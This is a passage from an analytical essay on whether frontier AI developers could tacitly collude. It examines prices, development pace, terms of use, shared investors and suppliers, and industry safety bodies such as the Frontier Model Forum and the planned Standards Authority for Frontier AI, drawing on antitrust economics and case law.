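Price coordination meets the first two Airtours conditions fairly well, because rivals can see each other's list prices and respond quickly. The third is harder to meet, because outsiders can undo the coordination. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, and that open models cost nearly 90% less than closed ones of similar measured quality. OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% five weeks after announcing the model. Woolf notes that without the cut, Luna would have lost to a DeepSeek model on OpenAI's chart of quality against cost.

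Prices for the most capable models have not fallen in the same way. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 at $1.25 per million input tokens, which Goldstein and Salib count as one-eighth the price of its previous best model. By June 2026 OpenAI's flagship cost $5, four times as much as GPT-5, and a month later Anthropic launched Opus 5 at the same input price. Du also finds no steady decline in flagship prices, but defines flagships as models costing more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model whose price falls to $5 or less leaves the category.

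Matching flagship prices could be a sign of coordination. They could also come from two companies with similar costs competing for the same customers, and the newer models may cost more to run. Another explanation requires only one company acting alone. *How should AI be priced?*, a Toulouse School of Economics paper, presents an economic model in which customers with the most valuable work stay with premium AI models when a cheap open one arrives, and the premium seller does best by cutting its prices for mid-range users. That would produce falling prices for small models and steady prices for flagships, which is roughly what happened in the summer of 2026.

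These prices are therefore poor evidence of collusion. If developers start to coordinate on price, they will most likely do so on flagship models, because these have the fewest sellers and outsiders can't yet match them.

### The pace of development

Developers can see when a rival releases a model, but not what the rival is training. A developer could respect a shared delay in releases while continuing to train better models and using them for its own research, which is the feedback loop that worries Korinek and Vipra. In that case, the race would continue at the same pace but be less visible.

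Retaliation may also come too late, because a company that discovers a breach can resume training but could need months to catch up. Goldstein and Salib estimate that followers can match today's best models in about six months. If so, a longer pause would erase most of the leaders' advantage. Talking openly might help the developers trust each other, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports concern inside the leading labs that working together would bring antitrust scrutiny.

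Embedded evaluators could make a breach much easier to detect. These are outside specialists who work inside a developer and can examine its unreleased models. Their purpose is to check safety, but they would also learn how quickly the company is progressing. If rivals need k periods to notice and respond to cheating, the condition for restraint among n companies becomes

$$\delta^k \ge 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

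For four companies, the threshold rises from 0.75 with a delay of one quarter to 0.93 with a delay of a year. In the earlier example of a fast-growing market, restraint held with a delay of one quarter but not two, so evaluators who shortened the delay by three months could determine whether it held. The real thresholds are probably higher, because a company that cheats on pace can get permanently ahead.

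Evaluators would help rivals enforce an agreement if they published prompt reports on each company, but an annual summary for the whole industry would hardly help. Safety information may be difficult to separate from competitive information, since a report on how dangerous a model is usually reveals something about how capable it is. Even if rivals detect a breach, they may hesitate to punish it if the only punishment is to start racing again, especially if they slowed down because they thought racing was dangerous.

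Evaluators would make a slowdown easier to enforce, whatever its purpose. Developers might want time to make their models safe, or they might want to sell existing models for longer before paying to replace them.

### Terms of use

Developers publish the rules on what customers may do with their models, so a rival can read a new rule the day it appears and copy it with almost no effort. The companies don't need to negotiate a common policy, because they can adopt the first one published. However, the case for expecting coordination here is theoretical and lacks the kind of measurements that exist for prices.

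Rival developers can converge on some rules without any threat of retaliation. Suppose one developer forbids customers to use its model's output to train a competing model. The rule protects that developer whether or not the others adopt it, and each of them has the same reason to do so. Customers could soon face identical terms from every developer, and the developers would be a bloc on this matter without colluding.

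Developers find it harder to sustain rules that lose them revenue. If every developer refuses to allow mass surveillance, the first to relent may win a very large contract. It could do so quietly, by leaving the ban on its website and granting an exception in a private agreement. This works like the secret discount to a large buyer that Stigler described, except that the buyer gets permission instead of a lower price. Coordination on terms should therefore be most stable where a rule costs the developers little and applies to many small customers. Customers who object can run an open-weight model themselves if they can do without the best capabilities.

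## Shared investors and suppliers

Rival companies that share investors have less reason to compete hard, even if their managers never talk to each other. Such common ownership is widespread in frontier AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. All three also sell chips or computing capacity to the companies they have invested in.

### How a shared owner could soften competition

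Suppose OpenAI cuts its prices and takes customers from Anthropic. OpenAI's profit rises by $100 million and Anthropic's falls by $150 million, because customers now pay less overall. An investor who owns 10% of OpenAI and nothing else gains $10 million. An investor who owns 10% of each company loses $5 million, so would rather OpenAI had left its prices alone. This effect does not depend on an agreement between the companies or a threat of retaliation.

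The investor's preference matters only if it affects the people who set prices. Shareholders vote for directors, and a large one may get a seat on the board. Investors can also influence executive pay. Executives compete harder for customers if their bonuses depend on beating rivals, and an investor who also holds shares in the rivals has little reason to support such bonuses. An investor who hears confidential plans from two developers could advise each with the other in mind. Investors may even weaken competition by doing nothing. Managers often prefer not to compete hard, and a shareholder with stakes in several rivals has less reason to push managers to win market share than a shareholder with a stake in only one.

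Economists disagree about how much any of these routes matters. *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (O'Brien, 2019) describes the question of how ownership turns into control as unsettled.

### A concentration index that counts owners

The HHI treats every company as independent, whoever owns it. Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, developed a framework that takes shared owners into account. The resulting index is the modified HHI, or MHHI:

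$$\text{MHHI} = \text{HHI} + \sum_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_j s_k \, \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{ij}\,\beta_{ik}}{\sum_i \gamma_{ij}\,\beta_{ij}}$$

Here, s is a company's market share in per cent, β_ij is the share of company j's profit that goes to investor i, and γ_ij is investor i's degree of control over company j. The fraction is how much company j's managers value a dollar of company k's profit relative to a dollar of company j's. It is zero if they ignore company k's profit and one if they treat the two companies as a single business.

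If four companies each have 25% of the market, the HHI is 2,500. In this example, one investor holds 10% of every company, and each shareholder's control matches its stake. Each of the 12 ways to pair a company with a rival contributes 25 × 25 = 625 points multiplied by the fraction, so common ownership can add at most 7,500 points.

If a single separate owner holds the other 90% of each company, the fraction is

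$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1^2 + 0.9^2} = \frac{0.01}{0.82} \approx 0.012$$

and common ownership adds about 91 points. That is slightly less than the 100 points that would count against a merger in such a market. If thousands of tiny shareholders hold the 90% instead, the squares of their stakes add up to almost nothing. The fraction is then 0.01/0.01 = 1, and the added concentration is 7,500 points. The total reaches 10,000, the same as for a monopoly.

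The investor owns 10% of each company in both cases, so the results differ only because of who else has a say. The second result assumes that managers would run all four companies in this investor's interest, against the interests of the owners of the other 90%. If the managers ignored the investor, common ownership would add nothing. The index is therefore only as reliable as its assumption about who controls the companies.

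### The evidence from airlines

The best-known test comes from American airlines, many of which share the same large institutional investors. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2014, published in the Journal of Finance in 2018), Azar, Schmalz and Tecu found that fares on a route tended to rise when common ownership among the airlines flying it rose. They estimated the effect at roughly 3 to 7%. Counting shared owners increased measured concentration by ten times the amount that antitrust authorities presumed likely to enhance market power.

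Investors might have bought airline shares because they expected fares to rise, which would produce the same correlation. To address this, Azar and colleagues also ran an analysis using only the ownership changes that resulted from the 2009 merger of two large investors, BlackRock and Barclays Global Investors. The correlation still held, and airfares are very unlikely to have been the reason for that merger.

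The economists Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed the result. The MHHI depends on market shares as well as ownership, and they used placebo tests to argue that market shares alone explained the correlation. The original team rejected that conclusion. O'Brien has a more basic objection, that the empirical work is poorly connected to economic theory and that people have misread it as a result.

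*Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* separates investors' holdings within the airline industry from their holdings across other industries. More common ownership within the industry was associated with higher fares, but more common ownership across industries was associated with lower ones. An investor who owns shares across the whole economy also owns companies that buy air travel, and gains through them when fares are low. Holdings by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds, were associated with lower fares, while holdings by other common owners were associated with higher fares.

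Researchers still disagree about whether common ownership raises prices. Tecu (2021), in *"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" at Seven Years*, stood by the finding that it was likely raising airline fares. Even if she is right, an effect of a few per cent would be very hard to detect in AI, where prices for a given level of quality fall by far more than that each year.

### Who owns the AI developers

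The largest corporate investors hold these stakes in the three American developers that are not long-established technology giants. SpaceX owns the company behind Grok.

| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 27% (October 2025) | non-voting shares (November 2026) | none known |
| Amazon | roughly 5% (July 2026) | 14.6%, non-voting (November 2026) | none known |
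| Google | none known | 13.4%, non-voting (November 2026) | a shareholder before the June 2026 listing |
| Nvidia | $30 billion invested in 2026 | non-voting shares (November 2026) | invested in xAI in January 2026 |
| SoftBank | about 13% (October 2026) | none known | none known |

The figures for Anthropic are the most reliable, because the company had to publish them when it listed on the stock market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports that Amazon and Google had invested about $51 billion, and that their shares were worth about $308 billion at the listing price. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all into shares. Alongside the listing, Anthropic sold $26 billion of non-voting shares to Google, Microsoft and the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC (Anthropic,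 2026).

OpenAI is still private, so its figures are less certain. In February 2026 it announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). Amazon's percentage comes from a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. SoftBank gave its own figure after its total investment reached $64.6 billion, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元* (2026). Microsoft's 27% dates from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and OpenAI's share sales since then have probably reduced it.

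SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* lists Google's parent company, Alphabet, among the investors that stood to profit from the IPO, so Google had stakes in at least two of its main rivals.

Some financial investors have also backed several developers. tmychow's *The Intelligence Consolidation* lists OpenAI and xAI among the investments of both Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, two Californian venture capital firms. Morningstar lists both firms as SpaceX shareholders, along with Thrive Capital, which has also invested in OpenAI. MGX, a fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI and xAI in 2024 and in Anthropic in February 2026. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has backed Anthropic and xAI. The developers named these funds when announcing the investments but did not give the size of each stake.

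Index funds, which buy every company in a stock index, will soon join the shared investors. They already hold Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. According to *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Cravath, Nasdaq now lets very large companies into its Nasdaq-100 index after as few as 15 trading days, while the S&P 500 still requires 12 months of trading and a profit. The S&P 500's rules keep SpaceX and Anthropic out for now.

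### Stakes without votes

Most of these investors have much less power than their stakes suggest. The shares that Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic carry no vote on general matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by the company's seven co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the general vote. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. An index fund that buys Anthropic's ordinary shares will get votes, but even all the ordinary shareholders together can't outvote the founders.

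The other American developers also have someone firmly in control. Elon Musk held 85.1% of the votes at SpaceX before it listed. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Google's two founders hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet. Microsoft and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation own similar shares of OpenAI, but only the foundation appoints the board (Pritchard, 2026, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*). These companies are much closer to the version of the MHHI example with a dominant separate owner than to the one with scattered shareholders. If shared investors have no control over any of the four companies in the example, they add nothing to concentration.

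A non-voting stake can still change the behaviour of the company that holds it. When Google takes a customer from Anthropic, Google loses 13.4 cents for every dollar of profit Anthropic loses. If each company had a quarter of the market, the stake would add about 84 points to the index (625 × 0.134), compared with 1,250 for a full merger. The index would rise far more, by about 4,700 points, if Google controlled Anthropic while receiving only 13.4% of its profits, because Google could then gain by sacrificing Anthropic's business to help its own.

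A one-way stake does less for tacit collusion than one might expect. With two companies, the usual threshold for the discount factor is 0.5. If one of them owns a fraction α of its rival, it earns more from restraint, and its threshold falls to

$$\delta \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{2}$$

With a 13.4% stake, Google's threshold would be 0.43. Anthropic's would still be 0.5, because Anthropic owns none of Google and would gain as much as before from undercutting it. Restraint lasts only if both companies keep to it, so Google's stake alone would not make it easier to sustain.

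### Chips and computing capacity

Suppliers can have leverage over a developer without owning any of it. Nvidia sells chips to most of the American developers, and when chips are scarce it has to decide who gets them first. Large orders also show Nvidia how much a customer plans to expand. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Nvidia's share purchases in the nine months to late October 2026 were nearly 12 times those of a year earlier. An analyst told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was now "double exposed", because a downturn in AI would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its investments. Google depends less on Nvidia and rents its own AI chips to Anthropic.

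Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. In the first nine months of 2026, about 44% of its revenue came from customers who bought Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. In its prospectus, Anthropic says these companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It acknowledges that they can see its prices and contract terms on their platforms, and warns that they may put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's.

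Google gets the fixed payments even if Claude's customers switch to Gemini, so those payments don't discourage it from competing. But Google also earns a fee when someone buys Claude through its cloud, so it gains slightly less from moving that customer to Gemini.

Suppliers also have a say in Anthropic's finances. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. After the listing, Google still had up to $10 billion to provide if Anthropic met certain conditions. Zinner adds that having these contractual rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

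SpaceX became a supplier to its rivals in 2026. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centres. *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026) gives the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The companies later expanded the deal, and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the new price at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. This makes Anthropic SpaceX's largest customer. Google signed a similar contract in June. It pays SpaceX $920 million a month for capacity that includes about 110,000 Nvidia chips (*SpaceX signs multi-year cloud deal with Google ahead of planned IPO*, The News International, 2026).

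Either side can end the Anthropic contracts on 90 days' notice, but one contract cannot be ended before January 2027 and the other before March 2027. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google can also leave its contract on 90 days' notice from 2027. SpaceX could therefore take away a large part of a rival's computing capacity within about three months, but it would lose billions of dollars in revenue.

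Contracts like these could help enforce an agreement on the pace of development. A data centre operator can see how heavily a customer is using its chips, which hints at when the customer is training a large model. If a company broke a shared slowdown, a supplier could also withdraw capacity, which would punish the company more directly than its rivals resuming the race. No public evidence shows that any supplier has used its position in this way. A developer that rents from several companies is also harder to watch and punish.

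Amazon, whose shares in Anthropic carry no vote, may instead have influenced the company by talking to US officials. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign users access to its strongest models, reportedly after Amazon intervened. The government lifted the restriction on June 30. If the report is right, Amazon helped bring about a serious restriction on a company it partly owns. That would be evidence of influence but hardly of softer competition, since the order cut Anthropic off from customers its rivals could still serve.

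### Merger review and shared directors

Few of these stakes give the investor anything close to the control that merger reviewers look for. Non-voting shares are even less likely to trigger a review, because buyers generally do not have to notify the US antitrust agencies before acquiring them. The agencies can still challenge a partial stake that harms competition, but they have to identify and prove the harm.

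Microsoft's investment in OpenAI shows how a deal can stay outside merger law even as its terms change. According to Vaithyanathan, the British authority found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI because it had invested in the company, was its exclusive supplier of computing capacity, and held an exclusive licence to its technology. The authority decided that this fell short of control, partly because OpenAI had begun to find other investors and suppliers. Microsoft later gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing capacity, but it also disclosed its 27% stake. Vaithyanathan would like authorities to be able to act on dependence that builds up through many small deals, but she accepts that a rule broad enough to do this would also cover a lot of ordinary investment.

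Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of these partnerships in January 2025, covering Microsoft's with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained equity, a share of revenue, and some rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. Staff warned that the deals could make it harder for other companies to get computing capacity and skilled engineers, and more expensive for the developers to change suppliers. The cloud companies also got sensitive technical and business information that others could not see. The report did not conclude that any partnership broke the law.

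American law is stricter about directors. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust statute, bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at once, with exceptions for small companies and small amounts of competing business. The government need not prove that the overlap did harm. The antitrust agencies also apply the ban to an investor that has different people represent it on the two boards. In 2009, Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, left Apple's board as the two companies increasingly competed and the FTC was looking into their shared directors.

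The law is less settled on observers, who attend board meetings but don't vote. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI until July 2024. The FTC and the Justice Department argued in a January 2025 court filing that companies can't use observers to get around section 8's ban. Section 8 does not restrict shareholding itself, so Amazon can own parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic as long as it stays off their boards.

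### What the investors want

Perhaps investors back rival developers because they don't know which will win. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, calls the technology companies' stakes hedges on their own AI work, since Google still profits if Gemini falls behind Claude. tmychow thinks venture firms that back five or more developers mostly lack conviction. On the view that only a few developers will survive if training costs keep rising, spreading money across many of them is "simply indecisive".

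This plausibly explains why investors bought the stakes, but it doesn't change what they gain or lose from owning them. An investor who bought into two rivals out of uncertainty still loses on one what they gain on the other.

A better reason to doubt that shared investors will soften competition is that the biggest of them are also suppliers. A price war between OpenAI and Anthropic would hurt Nvidia as a shareholder, but it might help it as a chipmaker if lower prices led people to use AI more. A joint slowdown in development would probably reduce both its chip orders and its investment gains. Nvidia and the cloud companies therefore have more reason to oppose a shared slowdown than to encourage one. Index funds own thousands of companies that buy AI, so they benefit when it is cheap. Venture firms with stakes in several developers don't sell chips or own shares across the wider economy,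 so they are closest to the investor in the textbook example, but they don't control any of the leading developers.

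## Industry bodies and common safety standards

Investors with stakes in several AI developers have little say over what any of them does. An industry body can affect the developers' conduct more directly, because the companies themselves meet and agree on what to do. The developers already have one, the Frontier Model Forum. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan another that would write safety standards.

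### What an industry body adds

An industry body gives rivals regular meetings, shared definitions, a channel for exchanging information, and a common position to present to governments. Each of these can make AI safer but can also help the rivals operate as a cartel.

Regular meetings let safety staff compare methods and warn each other about accidents. They also let rivals discuss a suspected breach of an understanding before anyone retaliates. In *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, Genesove and Mullin (2001) studied notes from the weekly meetings of the Sugar Institute, a trade association of American sugar refiners that began in the late 1920s. The refiners agreed on uniform terms of sale, which made secret discounts easier to spot, and used the meetings to decide whether a member had cheated. Prices rose even though the refiners did not fix prices or output.

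If developers define a dangerous capability in the same way, outsiders can compare their test results. But shared definitions also helped the sugar refiners, because every member knew what counted as a breach.

Information exchange is the hardest form of cooperation to protect from misuse. A trick that gets one chatbot to ignore its safety rules may work on others, so developers have reason to warn each other. Those warnings are most useful when they are recent and specific, but a cartel also needs recent, specific information about rivals. Developers can leave prices and release dates out of a warning about a flaw, but they can't report a dangerous capability without revealing how capable the model is.

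A common position among developers gives a government one clear technical answer instead of several conflicting ones. The government may then never hear about a disagreement that would have shown the answer was uncertain.

Companies can use cooperation on safety to delay safety improvements. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four largest American carmakers, which had agreed to develop pollution controls jointly. The department alleged that they had used the agreement to avoid competing on the technology and to delay installing it. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

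### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Its goals, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023), included promoting safety research, standards and independent evaluations. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. A mid-2025 copy of the forum's *Membership* page lists those six companies, but not xAI or any Chinese developer.

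A new member of the Frontier Model Forum has to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute. The first requirement rules out most small developers. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists Anthropic's head of global affairs among the companies' representatives, so the Forum's safety work is not fully separate from its members' dealings with governments.

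In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Banks have long exchanged similar warnings about hackers, but information about capabilities is more commercially sensitive.

Most of the Forum's public output is guidance. In July 2024 it published briefs on safety evaluations and basic security practices. A later technical report describes how companies test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. The Forum also runs a fund for independent safety research, and its 2026 website lists workstreams on biology, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, the security of AI systems and companies' safety frameworks. The guidance helps members learn from each other, but no one has to follow it.

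The Forum may be gaining a political role. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the White House's AI task force will communicate with the companies in the White House accord through the Forum instead of contacting each separately. The Reuters report of the same meeting does not mention this, so it is uncertain. If it is true, and SpaceX and Nvidia have not joined the Forum since 2025, those two companies would be communicating with the task force through an organisation they do not belong to.

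The industry has other joint bodies besides the Forum. Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 without any of the Forum's founders, as ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* reported. OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block later set up the Agentic AI Foundation to develop open technical standards for AI agents. Mexico Business News' *Major AI Labs Fall Short of Emerging Global Safety Standards* lists Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among its first members. Such standards can increase competition because customers can switch suppliers more easily if every company's agents connect to other software in the same way.

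### The case for common safety standards

Developers have mostly written their own safety rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies that had published policies for handling severe risks by March 2025 and twenty that had promised to. The policies share many elements but differ on important details. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* notes that Meta's policy requires safeguards only when a model has every capability needed to carry out a given threat, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic may act when it has some of them. Companies could therefore treat two equally dangerous models differently.

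The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that such frameworks have "weak teeth". Companies had published fuller versions, but some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides. A shared standard could supply all three and stop developers from choosing the most lenient auditor.

The strongest argument is that competition punishes a company for being careful. Suppose a developer gains b from testing a model thoroughly, perhaps by avoiding an expensive accident. The tests cost c, and the developer loses d in sales to rivals that release sooner. Acting alone, it will test only if

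$$b > c+d$$

Suppose safety tests are worth $30 million to a developer and cost $20 million to run, and the delay would lose it another $25 million by giving rivals a head start. Acting alone, the developer would skip the tests. If a common standard makes all its rivals test for equally long, none of them gains a head start, and the developer will test because the benefit exceeds the cost of the tests. The public gains too, since the developer's $30 million leaves out most of the harm that an accident would do to other people.

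A common standard protects a developer only from losing sales to other companies that follow it. Open-weight and foreign developers could still release sooner. The same calculation applies to restraint that has nothing to do with safety. If b is the extra profit from selling an old model for longer, delaying together becomes worthwhile for the same reason as testing together.

Government rules could avoid some of these problems, but they take time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Most of the strongest bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Formal international standards are also slow to change. According to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), recognised bodies approve them by consensus and review them every few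 years. An industry body could publish a usable rule sooner, and a regulator could later adopt or replace it.

Common standards also carry a technical risk. If two independent tests each miss 10% of dangerous flaws, only 1% will escape both, but if every developer relies on the same test, the full 10% will go undetected. Real tests often share blind spots, so the difference would be smaller in practice. Even so, a good standard should set a minimum and leave companies free to do more.

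### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokers. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already in talks when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination in September. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on Hassabis's idea with the other two, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

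The companies originally wanted the government involved. 李, drawing on The Information's reporting, writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but it stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, adds that Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it would go further, so they began planning their own body, partly at the government's request.

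Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively call their planned safety group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on September 24 that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and set qualifications for auditors. It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices.

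The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, and some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

Most of the possible leaders come from government and investment. They include Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026 and previously a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI and xAI. The companies have reportedly approached him about the chief executive's job, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The working group also discussed President Biden's science adviser Arati Prabhakar, former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and investor David Friedberg for leadership posts. It considered METR chief executive Beth Barnes as a scientific adviser, along with Paul Christiano, who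 advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The group had not formally approached everyone on the list, according to 李.

Most of these people do not work for the three founding companies, which would give SAFA some independence. A few have ties that a public regulator would have to manage. Barnes, for instance, would advise a body that sets the qualifications for organisations like METR.

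By early December the companies had not publicly announced a launch or a chief executive. Some of SAFA's intended work was already under way elsewhere. The six companies in the White House accord had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and adopt minimum internal standards by January 31. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises are voluntary and include no date for finishing an audit. The companies may therefore choose their auditors before SAFA has decided who is qualified.

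### How SAFA differs from FINRA

FINRA writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects the firms and punishes violations. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA, but SAFA would have no comparable supervisor.

| | FINRA | SAFA as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Registration under the Securities Exchange Act | None reported |
| Approval of rules | SEC, usually after public comment | No government approval |
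| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that trade securities for the public | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | None reported |

The law also bars FINRA's rules from fixing the commissions its members charge, discriminating unfairly between brokers, or burdening competition without good reason. The SEC can reject a rule that does any of these. SAFA would still have to obey antitrust law, but someone harmed by one of its rules might have to sue after the damage was done.

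SAFA might also have less power over its members than FINRA does. A broker expelled from FINRA can lose its business with the public. A developer that left SAFA could keep selling its models unless customers, insurers or legislators required certification. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies have not explained how they would enforce the rules. Without penalties, SAFA would be a weak regulator and would struggle to hold a cartel together.

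Government supervision doesn't guarantee that a self-regulator will protect competition. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, ran the Nasdaq stock market when dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 heavily traded stocks and found that dealers in 70 of them almost never used odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices to at least 25 cents, when it could have been 12.5. In 1996 the Justice Department accused 24 firms of pressuring dealers who broke this convention, and the firms settled. The SEC censured the association for failing to police its market. SEC supervision had not prevented the practice, but it gave a public agency the power to force changes afterwards.

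### How standards can exclude competitors

Two US Supreme Court cases show how companies can use a safety standard against a rival. In both, a private organisation wrote a technical code that many state or local governments adopted as law.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had long dominated the market. Hydrolevel, a newcomer, sold a version with a time delay and won over an important customer. A McDonnell & Miller executive was also vice-chairman of the committee responsible for the part of the engineering society's boiler code that covered these devices. He and colleagues met the committee's chairman and helped prepare a question to the society about time delays. The chairman drafted the reply, which implied that devices with time delays were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's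 sales staff then used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

The society argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Court held it liable anyway, because the people involved had acted with its apparent authority. They had not needed to change the code, since an unofficial interpretation was enough to put off customers. SAFA's rules would also need interpreting, for example to decide whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and a rival on the committee could use that decision to do the developer a lot of damage.

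*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring who wanted to keep plastic pipe out of the National Electrical Code. An expert panel had backed plastic pipe, but members of the fire protection association that wrote the code still had to vote on it. The steel companies and their allies recruited about 230 people to join the association and attend its meeting, where organisers used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. The proposal to allow plastic pipe lost by 394 votes to 390.

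Allied Tube had followed the association's rules. It argued that because so many governments adopted the code, trying to influence it amounted to petitioning them, which antitrust law generally protects. The Court rejected that defence. Fair voting rules are therefore not enough if companies with a financial interest can fill the meeting with their own voters. SAFA would need open membership and some way to stop its largest members from controlling the vote. Antitrust law has a separate test for whether a joint standard is reasonable.

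SAFA's most important decision may be its definition of a frontier model. 李 reports that SAFA would write the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation. Meta and many open-weight developers would probably fall outside the first round, but SAFA could cover them later if their models became capable enough. They might then face rules they had no part in writing. Some people in the industry already worry that SAFA will become a barrier to entry.

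If SAFA fixes the threshold at the level of today's best models, followers could cross it in about six months, by Goldstein and Salib's estimate of how fast they catch up, and the rules would soon cover much of the industry. If the threshold rises with the best model, the rules would fall mainly on the leaders, and models that were frightening a year earlier would need no evaluation. A fixed threshold makes more sense if the concern is what a model can do, since a biological weapon is just as dangerous when a better model exists.

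Audits also cost small developers proportionally more. A $5 million audit of each model would add about 0.5% to the cost of training GPT-5, if the estimate of $1 billion is right, but it would nearly double the cost of DeepSeek V3's training run, which was roughly $5 million. SAFA could reduce the burden by basing fees on revenue or by paying for small developers' tests.

Open-weight developers can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, or monitor everyone who uses it. A rule requiring either would exclude them however much they spent on safety. Such a rule may be justified, because users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. This makes it difficult to tell whether the rule is meant to improve safety or to exclude competitors. SAFA could make this kind of abuse less likely by specifying how low the risk must be and letting each developer choose how to achieve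 it.

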